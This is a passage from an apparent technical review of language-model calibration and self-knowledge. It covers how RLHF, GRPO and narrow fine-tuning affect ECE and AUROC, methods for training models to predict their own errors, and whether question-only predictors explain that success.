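With ordinary prompts, PPO did little harm here. ECE fell for Llama on commonsense and science questions and rose slightly for Mistral-7B on both, although the paper describes plain PPO as worsening calibration. But Llama's AUROC dropped almost to chance when a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, so that the reward model had one to evaluate. On grade-school mathematics, this version got 10.46% of the answers right, with an ECE of 0.8954 and an AUROC of 0.5. A model with the same accuracy that stated full confidence in every answer would have the same ECE and AUROC.

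The repair called PPO-M trains the reward model further on copies of responses with high and low scores, so that it learns to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how the reward is calculated. If $\hat r$ is the reward for the response with its confidence score removed, $\Delta$ a running average of such rewards, and $s$ the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the new reward is

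$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \Delta)\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

High confidence raises the reward for a response that scores above average and lowers it for one that scores below. The reward is linear in $s$, so the model always does best by reporting 0 or 1, the same flaw as in the absolute-error reward discussed earlier. Training with it still gave the lowest ECE in the table.

Neither repair made Llama's confidence better at ranking its commonsense answers than it was before PPO. For Mistral-7B on science questions, PPO-M reduced ECE from 0.095 before PPO to 0.011, but AUROC fell from 0.588 to 0.509. This result is close to Model A in the example of one hundred answers, whose confidence had excellent calibration but didn't help find errors. On the same questions, a version of PPO-M for DPO raised AUROC from 0.581 to 0.724 but made ECE slightly worse, from 0.085 to 0.097.

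None of these repairs requires questions with known answers, and PPO-C requires no extra training of the reward model. Scores on two tests of chat quality stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. The drawback is that the repairs use the reward model's score as a substitute for correctness, and the two can differ.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, propose a cause of overconfidence that doesn't depend on confident wording. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a model that matched them would give the preferred response 70% of the pair's combined probability. RLHF and DPO tend to push the share well above 70%, an effect called preference collapse. Xiao and colleagues argue that the effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether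 or not it is right.

This fits the earlier derivation, in which a modest difference in reward turned a 60/40 split into 92/8. But in their main experiments they never vary the amount of collapse while holding the rest of the tuning fixed, so collapse remains a plausible explanation that nobody has isolated. They also call the problem universal, though they chose their four models partly because they were badly calibrated. They mention that Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B did reasonably well in their tests.

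Their fix, calibration-aware fine-tuning, follows RLHF or DPO with ordinary supervised training on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using log loss. They tested it on 2,000 other questions from the same sources and compared it with temperature scaling.

| Model | ECE, original | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, repaired | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
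| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

On science questions from a dataset outside the training mix, the repair calibrated Olmo and Mistral far better than temperature scaling did, but temperature scaling did equally well or better for Llama and Vicuna. When GPT-4 compared chat responses side by side, it preferred the repaired version of two models and the original version of the other two. The repair requires a few thousand labelled questions, and the researchers tested it only on multiple choice. Their metrics don't include AUROC, so the lower ECE might come from a general reduction in confidence.

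A second version also trained the model to predict the text of the questions and added a penalty on calibration error. Llama's accuracy jumped to 83.4%, and its ECE was 0.090. Xiao and colleagues explain the higher ECE by proposing a critical accuracy above which perfect calibration is impossible. However, they define this threshold as the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model can reach, so the impossibility follows from the definition. The jump in accuracy is also odd, because accuracy on the outside science questions rose by less than two points. In a more informative extra run, which used the calibration penalty alone, the model drifted to random guessing, with 25% accuracy and an ECE near zero.

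### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Training with verifiable rewards does not use human preferences, so if it also makes models overconfident, a preference for confident wording cannot be the only cause. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports the results of training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO. Accuracy on five tests rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and the ECE of the token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248. On one of the tests, though, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The researchers therefore also calculated the error using only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and this error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

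The effect on ranking depended on the subject. For mathematics, the five token-probability AUROCs averaged 0.776 before training and 0.749 after (the paper prints the first average as 0.796, which doesn't match its five figures). Two of the mathematics tests are AIME competitions with only 30 problems each, so this small drop could be chance. Verbal confidence was worse before training and fell from 0.609 to 0.532. When the researchers trained the same model on programming instead, AUROC rose on all three tests, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788.

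In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B and rewarded it only for correct answers. They trained one version on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. On such questions, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and the ECE of verbal confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. Across six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. This rise is good evidence that the training harmed calibration on those datasets, because accuracy changed too little to cause or hide a change in ECE.

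This model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its errors both before and after training, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.56. A separate network could detect the errors better. When trained to judge solutions from the version of the model trained on mathematics, it reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.47 for that version's stated confidence. Damani and colleagues then added a Brier term to the reward, which trains confidence directly.

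Calibration can depend as much on a detail of the training algorithm as on the reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to state the probability that switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell, and rewarded it with the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual result. This is a proper scoring rule, so reporting the true probability should earn the highest expected reward. Training with GRPO still gave an ECE of 0.292, compared with 0.038 for PPO. GRPO's ECE fell to 0.036 when the researchers removed one step, the division of rewards by their standard deviation.

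A small example shows why dividing by the standard deviation does harm. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and the model samples two predictions, 0.7 and 0.8. When the event happens, 0.8 scores 0.13 higher than 0.7; when it doesn't, 0.8 scores 0.41 lower. On average 0.8 scores worse, because $0.7 \times 0.134 - 0.3 \times 0.405 \approx -0.03$. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size, so 0.8 comes out ahead because it wins 70% of the time. Training then reinforces 0.8, and later 0.9, since a larger loss in score no longer brings a larger penalty for overconfidence. In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO pushed every prediction to the highest or lowest value available.

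This also damaged discrimination, because different probabilities tended to end up at the same extreme value. AUROC was 0.69 with the division and 0.72 without it. In the simulation, it was 0.75 with the division and 0.82 without it. AUROC here measures how well the model predicted experimental outcomes, not how well it recognised its own errors. The mechanism applies when an algorithm rewards stated probabilities, so it doesn't explain overconfidence after training on correctness alone.

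*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all this. It compares six reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before answering, with ordinary assistants built on the same four base models. Across six sets of questions, the reasoning models' verbal confidence was better by every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On one set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 answered fewer correctly than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%), but it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

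These are released models, which differ in more than one training step, and at least one of the six, R1-Distill-Qwen, learned by imitating another model's reasoning instead of by reinforcement learning. Yoon and colleagues also give evidence that the benefit comes from the deliberation. When they interrupted the reasoning at successive points and asked for an answer and a confidence, calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on. Calibration got worse when they removed the parts where the model explored alternatives, and ordinary assistants became better calibrated when the prompt contained examples of such exploration. Training on correctness can thus raise confidence, while the longer reasoning it encourages gives the model more to base that confidence on.

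### Narrow tuning on small datasets

Adapting a model to one task usually involves training it repeatedly on a small set of labelled examples, much as the overconfident image classifiers were trained. In *Functional-Level Uncertainty Quantification for Calibrated Fine-Tuning on LLMs*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) assume that this often leaves models overconfident, but their results for Llama-3.1-8B only partly support that assumption.

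| ECE (percentage points) | Untuned model | Plain LoRA | Mixture of adapters | UQ4CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, easy | 13.8 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| Science, hard | 11.3 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 4.4 |
| Elementary science facts | 11.4 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Climate | 14.6 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 9.4 |

Plain LoRA raised ECE on one of the four tasks, the hard science questions, even though accuracy rose from 74.3% to 78.2%. On the other three, ECE fell, but accuracy also rose, by 15 points on the elementary science facts, so the model could still have become more confident in its errors. The calibration-aware fine-tuning described above is also narrow tuning with log loss, and it reduced ECE sharply. Whether such tuning raises or lowers ECE seems to depend on how confident the model was at the start and how long it was trained.

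UQ4CT, the researchers' own method, gives each layer several LoRA adapters and a small router that chooses two of them for each input. A router that puts most of its weight on its two choices counts as confident. During training, an added loss

$$\left(\mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}] - \text{router confidence}\right)^2$$

pushes that confidence towards 1 on right answers and towards 0 on wrong ones. The mixture of adapters without this loss did no better than plain LoRA overall, so the loss deserves most of the credit. Compared with plain LoRA, UQ4CT cut ECE by 32 to 69%, in line with the reported reduction of more than 25%, and on the three science tasks it kept about the same accuracy. The advantage over the strongest alternative is smaller. A Bayesian form of LoRA that averages ten sampled adapters had a lower ECE on the easy science questions (3.4) and came close on the elementary facts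 (3.8). This main comparison covers accuracy and ECE but not AUROC.

### Causes of miscalibration and of lost discrimination

The clearest causes of miscalibration are a reward model that rewards stated confidence, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation when the reward scores a stated probability. In both cases, changing only that component removed much or most of the excess confidence. Rewarding correctness alone also raised a base model's calibration error on unfamiliar tasks. The evidence that preference collapse causes miscalibration is weaker, and the evidence on narrow tuning is mixed. Training with log loss on example answers repaired calibration in two of these studies, so it is not harmful in itself, but those examples were labelled test-style questions, unlike most instruction data.

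The claim that tuning damages discrimination is well supported only for verbal confidence. Under PPO, the discrimination of Llama's verbal confidence fell nearly to chance while its accuracy rose, and retraining the reward model restored part of what was lost. For token probabilities, the controlled runs show small changes in both directions. One model had nearly every confidence at 1.000 and could still rank its answers about as well as before. A tuned model's token probabilities can therefore remain useful for finding errors even when its stated confidence does not.

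## Experiments that train models to predict their own accuracy

If a fine-tuned model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its errors, researchers can train the confidence directly. They collect the model's answers, grade each as right or wrong, and train the model to predict the grades. This usually improves both calibration and discrimination. But a higher AUROC does not show whether the model has learned to recognise its errors, which topics it tends to get wrong, or simply to report how strongly it favours one answer.

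### Learning from graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, drew about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets and graded the answers of six models, the base and assistant versions of Mistral 7B and of two sizes of Llama 2. They then trained three kinds of predictor, each given the question and the model's answer. The first was a probe, here a small neural network that took the last-layer activations of the unchanged model as input. The second added LoRA adapters to the model, so training could also change the activations. The third, a trained form of P(True), also used LoRA but took its confidence from the probability the model assigned to "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct.

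The probe beat untrained methods on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When the models had to answer without the options, good results required LoRA. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000. The learned confidence also remained reliable on social science questions, though the training data contained almost none.

A predictor may learn which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, without assessing the model's answers. Kapoor and colleagues compare this shortcut to a listener who speaks only English but knows how often a friend makes mistakes in each foreign language, and so can guess when the friend is likely to err by recognising the language. To test for it, they replaced the models' answers in the training data with wrong options but kept the original marks, so that a predictor could learn only from the questions. This predictor did about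 as well as the probe but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers, so the shortcut explains some but not all of the success.

The rest may not be self-knowledge either. A trained Mistral 7B was better at ranking Llama 2 7B's answers by how likely they were to be correct than Llama 2 7B was. Judging an answer takes knowledge of the subject, and another model may have more of it.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether people use such confidence scores. In a preliminary study, 181 participants took a multiple-choice exam with Mistral 7B's answers and a confidence score for each. Participants relied more on confident answers when the scores came from a trained predictor, and mostly ignored the scores when they were random. The weakest participants benefited most, while average accuracy changed little.

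### Consistency as the target

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used a finer training target than whether a single answer was right. They sampled ten answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, measured the agreement among them, and looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, an agreement of 8 out of 10 might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%. Each training example contained the most common answer and this accuracy, with a little random noise added, as the stated confidence. After training, the model needs to produce only one answer to state a confidence.

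The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on the first three datasets together.

| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (new) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
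| Law (new) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Accuracy barely changed, so greater ability cannot explain the higher AUROCs. However, the very large initial calibration errors partly result from how the test questions were chosen. For the three training datasets, the researchers filtered both the training and test questions, removing many on which all ten samples agreed. This lowered accuracy and made an overconfident model look worse than it would on ordinary questions. The gains were smaller on new subjects, and calibration got worse on TruthfulQA.

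Steyvers and colleagues also trained copies of GPT-4.1-mini to state the raw agreement, without converting it into an accuracy. The conversion lowered ECE by 0.27 but left AUROC unchanged, as expected from a rescaling that mostly keeps the order. The correct answers in the training data thus only set the scale, and anything the model learned about ranking its answers came from its own consistency.

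A second task tested whether the model had learned one general way to judge its reliability. The model saw two questions and had to choose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on single-question confidence did not improve these choices, or vice versa, and Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines. Compared with single-question training alone, training on both tasks together raised AUROC on the three new subjects by 0.03 and lowered ECE by 0.04. Llama's single-question confidence improved by similar amounts, but its score for choosing the question with the more consistent answer fell from 0.69 to 0.66.

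Training sometimes transfers between tasks, as *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) reports for Llama-3.1-8B. In one task, the model stated its confidence. In the other, the Delegate Game, it decided whether to answer a question or pass it on. Training on the game, with only "answer" or "delegate" as labels, also improved the stated confidence. Deciding whether to answer one question is perhaps more like stating confidence in it than choosing between two questions is, which could explain the difference from Steyvers and colleagues' result.

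The ICML study scored a model's stated confidence by how well it matched the model's uncertainty over the answer options in a separate run. The study therefore supports the claim that training helps a model report its own uncertainty, but a model could report its uncertainty perfectly and still be confident in its errors. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) reports that the design of the Delegate Game discourages another shortcut, judging questions by how hard they look. In most cases, models' decisions in the game followed the spread of their answers more closely than their self-reported confidence did, even after controlling for such surface cues.

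### Rewards for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can train a model's stated confidence while the model is still learning to answer. Damani and colleagues added a Brier term to the reward for correctness. Accuracy on their multi-paragraph questions was almost the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning (62.1% against 63.0%), but ECE was 0.03 instead of 0.37, and the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.69 instead of 0.50.

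The ordinary model's answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, though, so a user who could read them could already rank that model's answers about as well. The researchers had also removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so a model could lower its confidence just by noticing that evidence was missing. The result on six other datasets is more impressive. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the ordinary model's answer probabilities, although the ECE was still 0.21.

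The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. Without this analysis, its ECE on the original task rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward accounts for most of the improvement.

In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) replaced the right-or-wrong outcome in the reward with a target based on repeated sampling. They measured how much Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's sampled answers varied in meaning and used graded answers to convert this variation into a probability of error. The model then lost reward in proportion to the difference between its stated uncertainty and this probability, with a small tolerance. This absolute-error reward does not encourage extreme reports, because the target is a probability rather than 0 or 1.

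| Training | ECE, trivia and search questions | AUROC, trivia and search questions | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with reasoning | 34.2% | 66.2% | 22.3% | 62.2% |
| Brier reward | 15.7% | 83.4% | 33.3% | 66.9% |
| Target from sampling | 7.2% | 81.5% | 3.2% | 66.7% |

Jenane and colleagues describe the low ECE on mathematics, which was not part of the training, as robust generalisation. However, the result comes from one model and one outside dataset, and the average confidence may have happened to match the accuracy. The two rewards led to nearly the same AUROC, so the model did not become better at ranking its answers.

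Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained a model to give a yes-or-no judgement instead of a number. The model answered a trivia question in one conversation and replied to "Do you know the answer to the following question?" in another. It earned one point if its answer was right and another if its yes or no matched whether the answer was right. To train both replies together, the researchers made copies of the model with small random changes to the parameters, scored each copy, and moved the model's parameters towards the changes that scored well.

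If the model's answer is right with probability $p$, replying "yes" earns $p + p = 2p$ on average and replying "no" earns $p + (1-p) = 1$. "Yes" is better whenever $p$ is above one half, so the reward trains the model to judge whether $p$ exceeds one half, not to estimate $p$ itself. Even so, the relative probability of "yes" became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC rose to about 0.75 in all three Qwen2.5 models tested, from 0.60 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

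Park and colleagues' main score, type-2 $d'$, applies the formula for $d'$ to the self-reports, comparing how often the model replied "yes" when its answer was right with how often it did so when its answer was wrong. Across the five tuned models, the score rose from between 0.04 and 0.64 before training to between 0.89 and 1.02 afterwards. Accuracy also rose in four of them, by up to 16 percentage points, which could have raised the score. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gives cleaner evidence because its score rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell by one percentage point.

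The benefit carried over to a prompt the model had never seen in training, which allowed it to answer "I don't know". Park and colleagues counted the questions that the 3-billion-parameter model either answered correctly or declined to answer when it would have been wrong. The share of such questions rose from 60% to 78%.

Park and colleagues also wanted to rule out that the model was reacting to familiar names. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B half of a set of questions and answers about invented events, then trained its self-reports on ordinary trivia. On the invented events, its type-2 d' rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while its accuracy stayed at about 51%. They conclude that the model refers to its internal state. But the model was taught half of the answers and got about half right, so it may mostly have known the questions it had seen and missed the others. If so, it could have predicted its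 success just by recognising those questions.

### Separating accuracy from consistency

The answers a model gives most consistently are usually the ones it gets right. A model whose confidence tracks its consistency can therefore score almost as well as one whose confidence tracks its accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) designed the experiments in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* to distinguish these two kinds of confidence.

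They used ten open models, two base and eight tuned, and gave them factual and arithmetic questions with four or ten options. The models answered directly, without reasoning. One can then read the probability of every option and calculate both quantities exactly. Accuracy on a question is the probability of the correct option. Output consistency is

$$1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options, a measure of their spread, and $M$ is the number of options. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if a single option has all the probability.

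Yax and colleagues added LoRA adapters and a linear probe at the end of the network. They gave the model each question with its options and asked it to estimate its chance of being right before any answer was produced. The training loss was based on the squared difference between this estimate and the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. With the adapters switched on, the model could no longer answer questions, so the original model supplied the answers and the adapted one predicted how well the original would do.

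The data came in five versions: MMLU-Pro with either four or ten answer options, medical questions with four, and arithmetic with either four or ten. In each version, the researchers held out whole topics for testing. These included computer science, history and philosophy for MMLU-Pro, and ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases for the medical questions. For arithmetic, the held-out topic was multiplication by a one-digit number.

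Before training, the models' verbal confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy on the held-out topics, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and every model improved on every dataset. But the first figure is for percentages the models wrote and the second is for numbers from a probe, so the method differs as well as the training. Yax and colleagues chose verbal confidence as the baseline because an untrained probe's output is arbitrary. The original model's option probabilities would have been a more demanding baseline, since they are available without training and already contain the output consistency.

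### One wrong option at 95%

Suppose a model gives 95% to one wrong option on a four-option question and splits the other 5% evenly. Its accuracy on this question is 0.017, but its output consistency is

$$1 - \frac{-0.95\log 0.95 - 3 \times 0.0167\log 0.0167}{\log 4} \approx 1 - \frac{0.253}{1.386} \approx 0.82$$

On another question, the model assigns 95% probability to the correct option. The consistency is again 0.82, but the accuracy is 0.95. A predictor that detects only how concentrated the probabilities are cannot distinguish these two questions.

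If the favoured option is right on 80% of such questions, average accuracy on them is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.017 \approx 0.76$. This average is the single prediction that minimises squared error, so a predictor of this kind should learn to predict 0.76 for all of these questions, including the confident errors.

| The model's probabilities | Accuracy | Output consistency | Best prediction from consistency alone |
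|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on a wrong option | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 25% on every option | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 95% on the correct option | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

A plot of these predictions against accuracy is U-shaped. Confidence is high where accuracy is low because the model strongly prefers a wrong option, low where it has no preference, and high again where accuracy is high. Yax and colleagues found this pattern for Qwen3.5-9B on the held-out medical topics. The trained confidence strongly overestimated accuracy on many questions where accuracy was close to zero. It also never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, although accuracy often did. Predicting accuracy below chance requires evidence that the model's preferred option is probably wrong.

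The same confidences rose almost linearly with output consistency, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for accuracy. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

### Near and far from the training questions

The researchers suspected that the difference depended on how similar the test questions were to the training questions. One-digit multiplication closely resembles the other arithmetic in the training data, while ophthalmology and psychiatry have less in common. To check this, they tested every trained model on the held-out questions of all five datasets. They subtracted the correlation between confidence and consistency from the correlation between confidence and accuracy, so a positive number means that confidence followed accuracy more closely than it followed consistency.

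| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects and medicine | −0.14 |
| Academic subjects or medicine | All five datasets | −0.13 |

The last row is the most informative. Even on arithmetic questions, the confidence of models trained on other subjects followed consistency. Confidence followed accuracy only when models had trained on similar questions.

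Yax and colleagues found the same relationship for individual questions. They used a separate model to measure how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to the closest training questions. The less similar a question was, the closer confidence was to consistency relative to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. Small differences mean little because accuracy and consistency are on different scales. For example, an even split over four options gives an accuracy of 0.25 but a consistency of 0.

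The models' confidence began to track their consistency early in training. With further training on the academic or medical questions, it came to track accuracy almost perfectly on those questions, but it still tracked consistency on the held-out topics. The models had in effect memorised how well they did on particular questions.

Yax and colleagues repeated the experiments with the probe halfway through the network to test whether the original probe had simply copied consistency from the end, where the answer probabilities are nearly final. The average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but on academic and medical questions confidence still followed consistency more than accuracy, by about the same margin. On arithmetic, confidence had followed accuracy more than consistency, but that difference almost disappeared. Consistency can therefore be predicted well before the output,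 while tracking accuracy seems to need the later layers.

### What the models may have learned

Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge because it depends on a property of the model's own state, how concentrated its beliefs are. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge because the model learns during training how well it does on certain questions, much as an observer might learn which subjects a student is good at. This third-person knowledge is of little use on unfamiliar topics, whereas a model can assess its consistency on any question.

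They attribute the hidden confident errors to falsehoods in the training text, which a model may learn as firmly as truths. The consistency of the model's answers is then the best available evidence of whether they are correct.

The arithmetic result may need another explanation, however. All the test questions came from one topic, so confidence based only on the model's usual accuracy on that topic would be nearly the same for every question and could not have a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on individual questions. The adapters may have learned to do the arithmetic. The training target is the probability of the correct option, so a network that can find this option can predict the target better. The trained network would then detect errors because it had become better at multiplication than the model it was judging.

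The comparison of correlations also does not rule out some error detection on topics outside the training data. Even if confidence correlates more strongly with consistency than with accuracy, it can still be slightly lower for consistently wrong answers than for equally consistent right ones. A more direct test would measure the AUROC of confidence only on questions with high consistency.

Steyvers and colleagues' comparison task gives mixed support for the importance of consistency. On TruthfulQA, the trained GPT-4.1-mini chose the question with the more consistent answer in 68% of pairs. When it got just one of the two questions right, it chose that question only 56% of the time. This fits the idea that misconceptions can make a model consistently wrong. On the medical questions, though, it was slightly better at choosing the question it got right (80%) than the one it answered more consistently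 (75%).

Yax and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only multiple-choice questions without reasoning, used only a few datasets, and measured distance with a single model. They say their ten models range from 3 to 9 billion parameters, but one of them, phi-4, has about 14 billion. They compressed all the models to 4-bit precision to fit them on one processor. Larger models could behave differently, and so could models that reason before stating a confidence, because they might detect a contradiction while reasoning.

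### Why consistency is still useful

A confidence score that only tracks how consistently a model favours one answer can still identify most of its errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it strongly favours one option, which is right 54 times. On the other 40 its probabilities are spread out, and its top choice is right 14 times. If its confidence is high for the first group and low for the second, the AUROC is about 0.80. Someone who checked the 40 low-confidence answers by hand would catch 26 of the 32 errors and miss the six in the high-confidence group. Of the 60 unchecked answers, 90% would be right.

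The better a model knows a subject, the more often its consistent answers are right, which makes consistency a better signal of accuracy. In Yax and colleagues' experiments, this signal also worked on new topics, whereas accuracy tracking did not. For multiple-choice questions, one can calculate consistency directly from the option probabilities, so there is little need to train a model to report it. Training is more useful for free-text answers, where measuring consistency would otherwise mean sampling ten answers to every question and comparing their meanings.

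## Can an outsider predict the errors as well?

Suppose a tuned model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.8. An outsider, here a question-only predictor, might do just as well. It may learn from a record of which earlier questions the model got right, but for a new question it is given only the question, not the model's answer, probabilities or activations. If it also reaches 0.8, the model's score is no evidence of self-knowledge, because features of the questions are enough to produce it.

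If the model and the outsider predict the errors equally well, the model may still have self-knowledge, because the two could be using different evidence. In that case, a predictor that combined them would beat both. The model could also win without self-knowledge if the outsider understands the questions less well, so the result depends heavily on the choice of outsider.

### Confidence based on subject alone

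A model gets 90 of 100 science questions right and 30 of 100 history questions right. It gives every science answer a confidence of 90% and every history answer 30%. Anyone who knew each question's subject and the model's past scores could assign the same numbers.

The ECE is 0. For the AUROC, there are 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, which make 9,600 pairs.

| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Points |
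|---|---|---|---|
| Science | History | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| Science | Science | 900 | 450 |
| History | History | 2,100 | 1,050 |
| History | Science | 300 | 0 |

The total is 7,800 points, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. But every pair within a subject is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5 for science alone and for history alone.

A second confidence is high on 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones in both subjects. Its AUROC is 0.75 within science, within history and overall. Unlike the first confidence, it carries information about individual answers, but its overall AUROC is lower. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of such reversals and relates them to Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a pattern that holds within each one.

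*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives the general formula, with $\lambda$ for the share of pairs that come from the same group:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.31, the AUROC within subjects is 0.5 and the AUROC between them is 0.95. The groups can also be single questions that a model has answered several times. A question-only predictor then scores exactly 0.5 within each group, because it gives every attempt at a question the same number. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measured both parts for a form of token-level certainty called the logit gap. The AUROC was 0.80 when the right and wrong answers were to different questions, and 0.58 when they were to the same question. Because 99% of the pairs were of the first kind, the overall AUROC was also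 0.80. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) adds a further restriction for agents, which work through a task in many steps. It compares confidences only at the same step, because the position in a task could predict failure by itself.

Most studies grade only one answer per question, so there are no pairs of answers to the same question to compare. Researchers then have to build a predictor that uses only the question and measure how much adding the model's own signals improves it.

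### Predicting Llama's errors from the question

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) did this for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. They describe three main shortcuts that let a predictor succeed without any information about the model's state.

One shortcut is an incomplete answer key. In ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A predictor can learn that answers to questions about someone's field of work are often marked wrong, but that pattern comes from the answer key. Another shortcut is the subject, as in the example above. The last is the type of question. On Mintaka, another set of factual questions, Llama got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those with a numerical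 answer. Guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right.

Seo and colleagues suspected that other shortcuts remained undiscovered, so they measured the total effect of shortcuts. They passed each question through sBERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether Llama would answer correctly. The encoder is about 350 times smaller than Llama and holds little factual knowledge, so it should pick up mainly the topic and form of a question. For comparison, they trained a probe on Llama's activations at the point where its answer begins. They also tested a simpler signal, the probabilities of the most likely first tokens when they prompted Llama to answer in one word.

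The researchers then made the shortcuts harder to use by training and testing the predictors on different subjects. They did this for ParaRel, Mintaka and Explain, which asks for longer explanations of a person or work. ParaRel had 15 subjects for training and 16 others for testing. For Mintaka, they also removed yes-or-no and numerical questions.

| AUROC | Encoder, question only | Probe on Llama | One-word confidence |
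|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subjects | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.692 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.731 |
| Mintaka, all questions | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.721 |
| Mintaka, shortcuts reduced | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.755 |
| Explain, same subjects | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.629 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.623 |

On ParaRel with the same subjects, an encoder with no access to Llama's internal state scored within 0.062 of the probe. On new subjects, the encoder fell close to chance. The probe still did clearly better, but it lost much of its accuracy, so it had also relied on patterns tied to particular subjects. Its AUROC of 0.703 was calculated across the 16 new subjects together, and these differ in difficulty. Llama's activations may reflect how familiar a whole subject is, so part of that score may come from separating easy subjects from hard ones rather than detecting errors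 within a subject.

The one-word confidence held up best. It did much worse than the probe on the original ParaRel test but better on new subjects, probably because it has only a couple of adjustable settings, which leaves little room to learn shortcuts. Explain was an exception, since the first word of a long explanation reveals little about whether the rest will be right.

### Whether the two sources add up

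Seo and colleagues estimate the model's self-awareness by subtraction:

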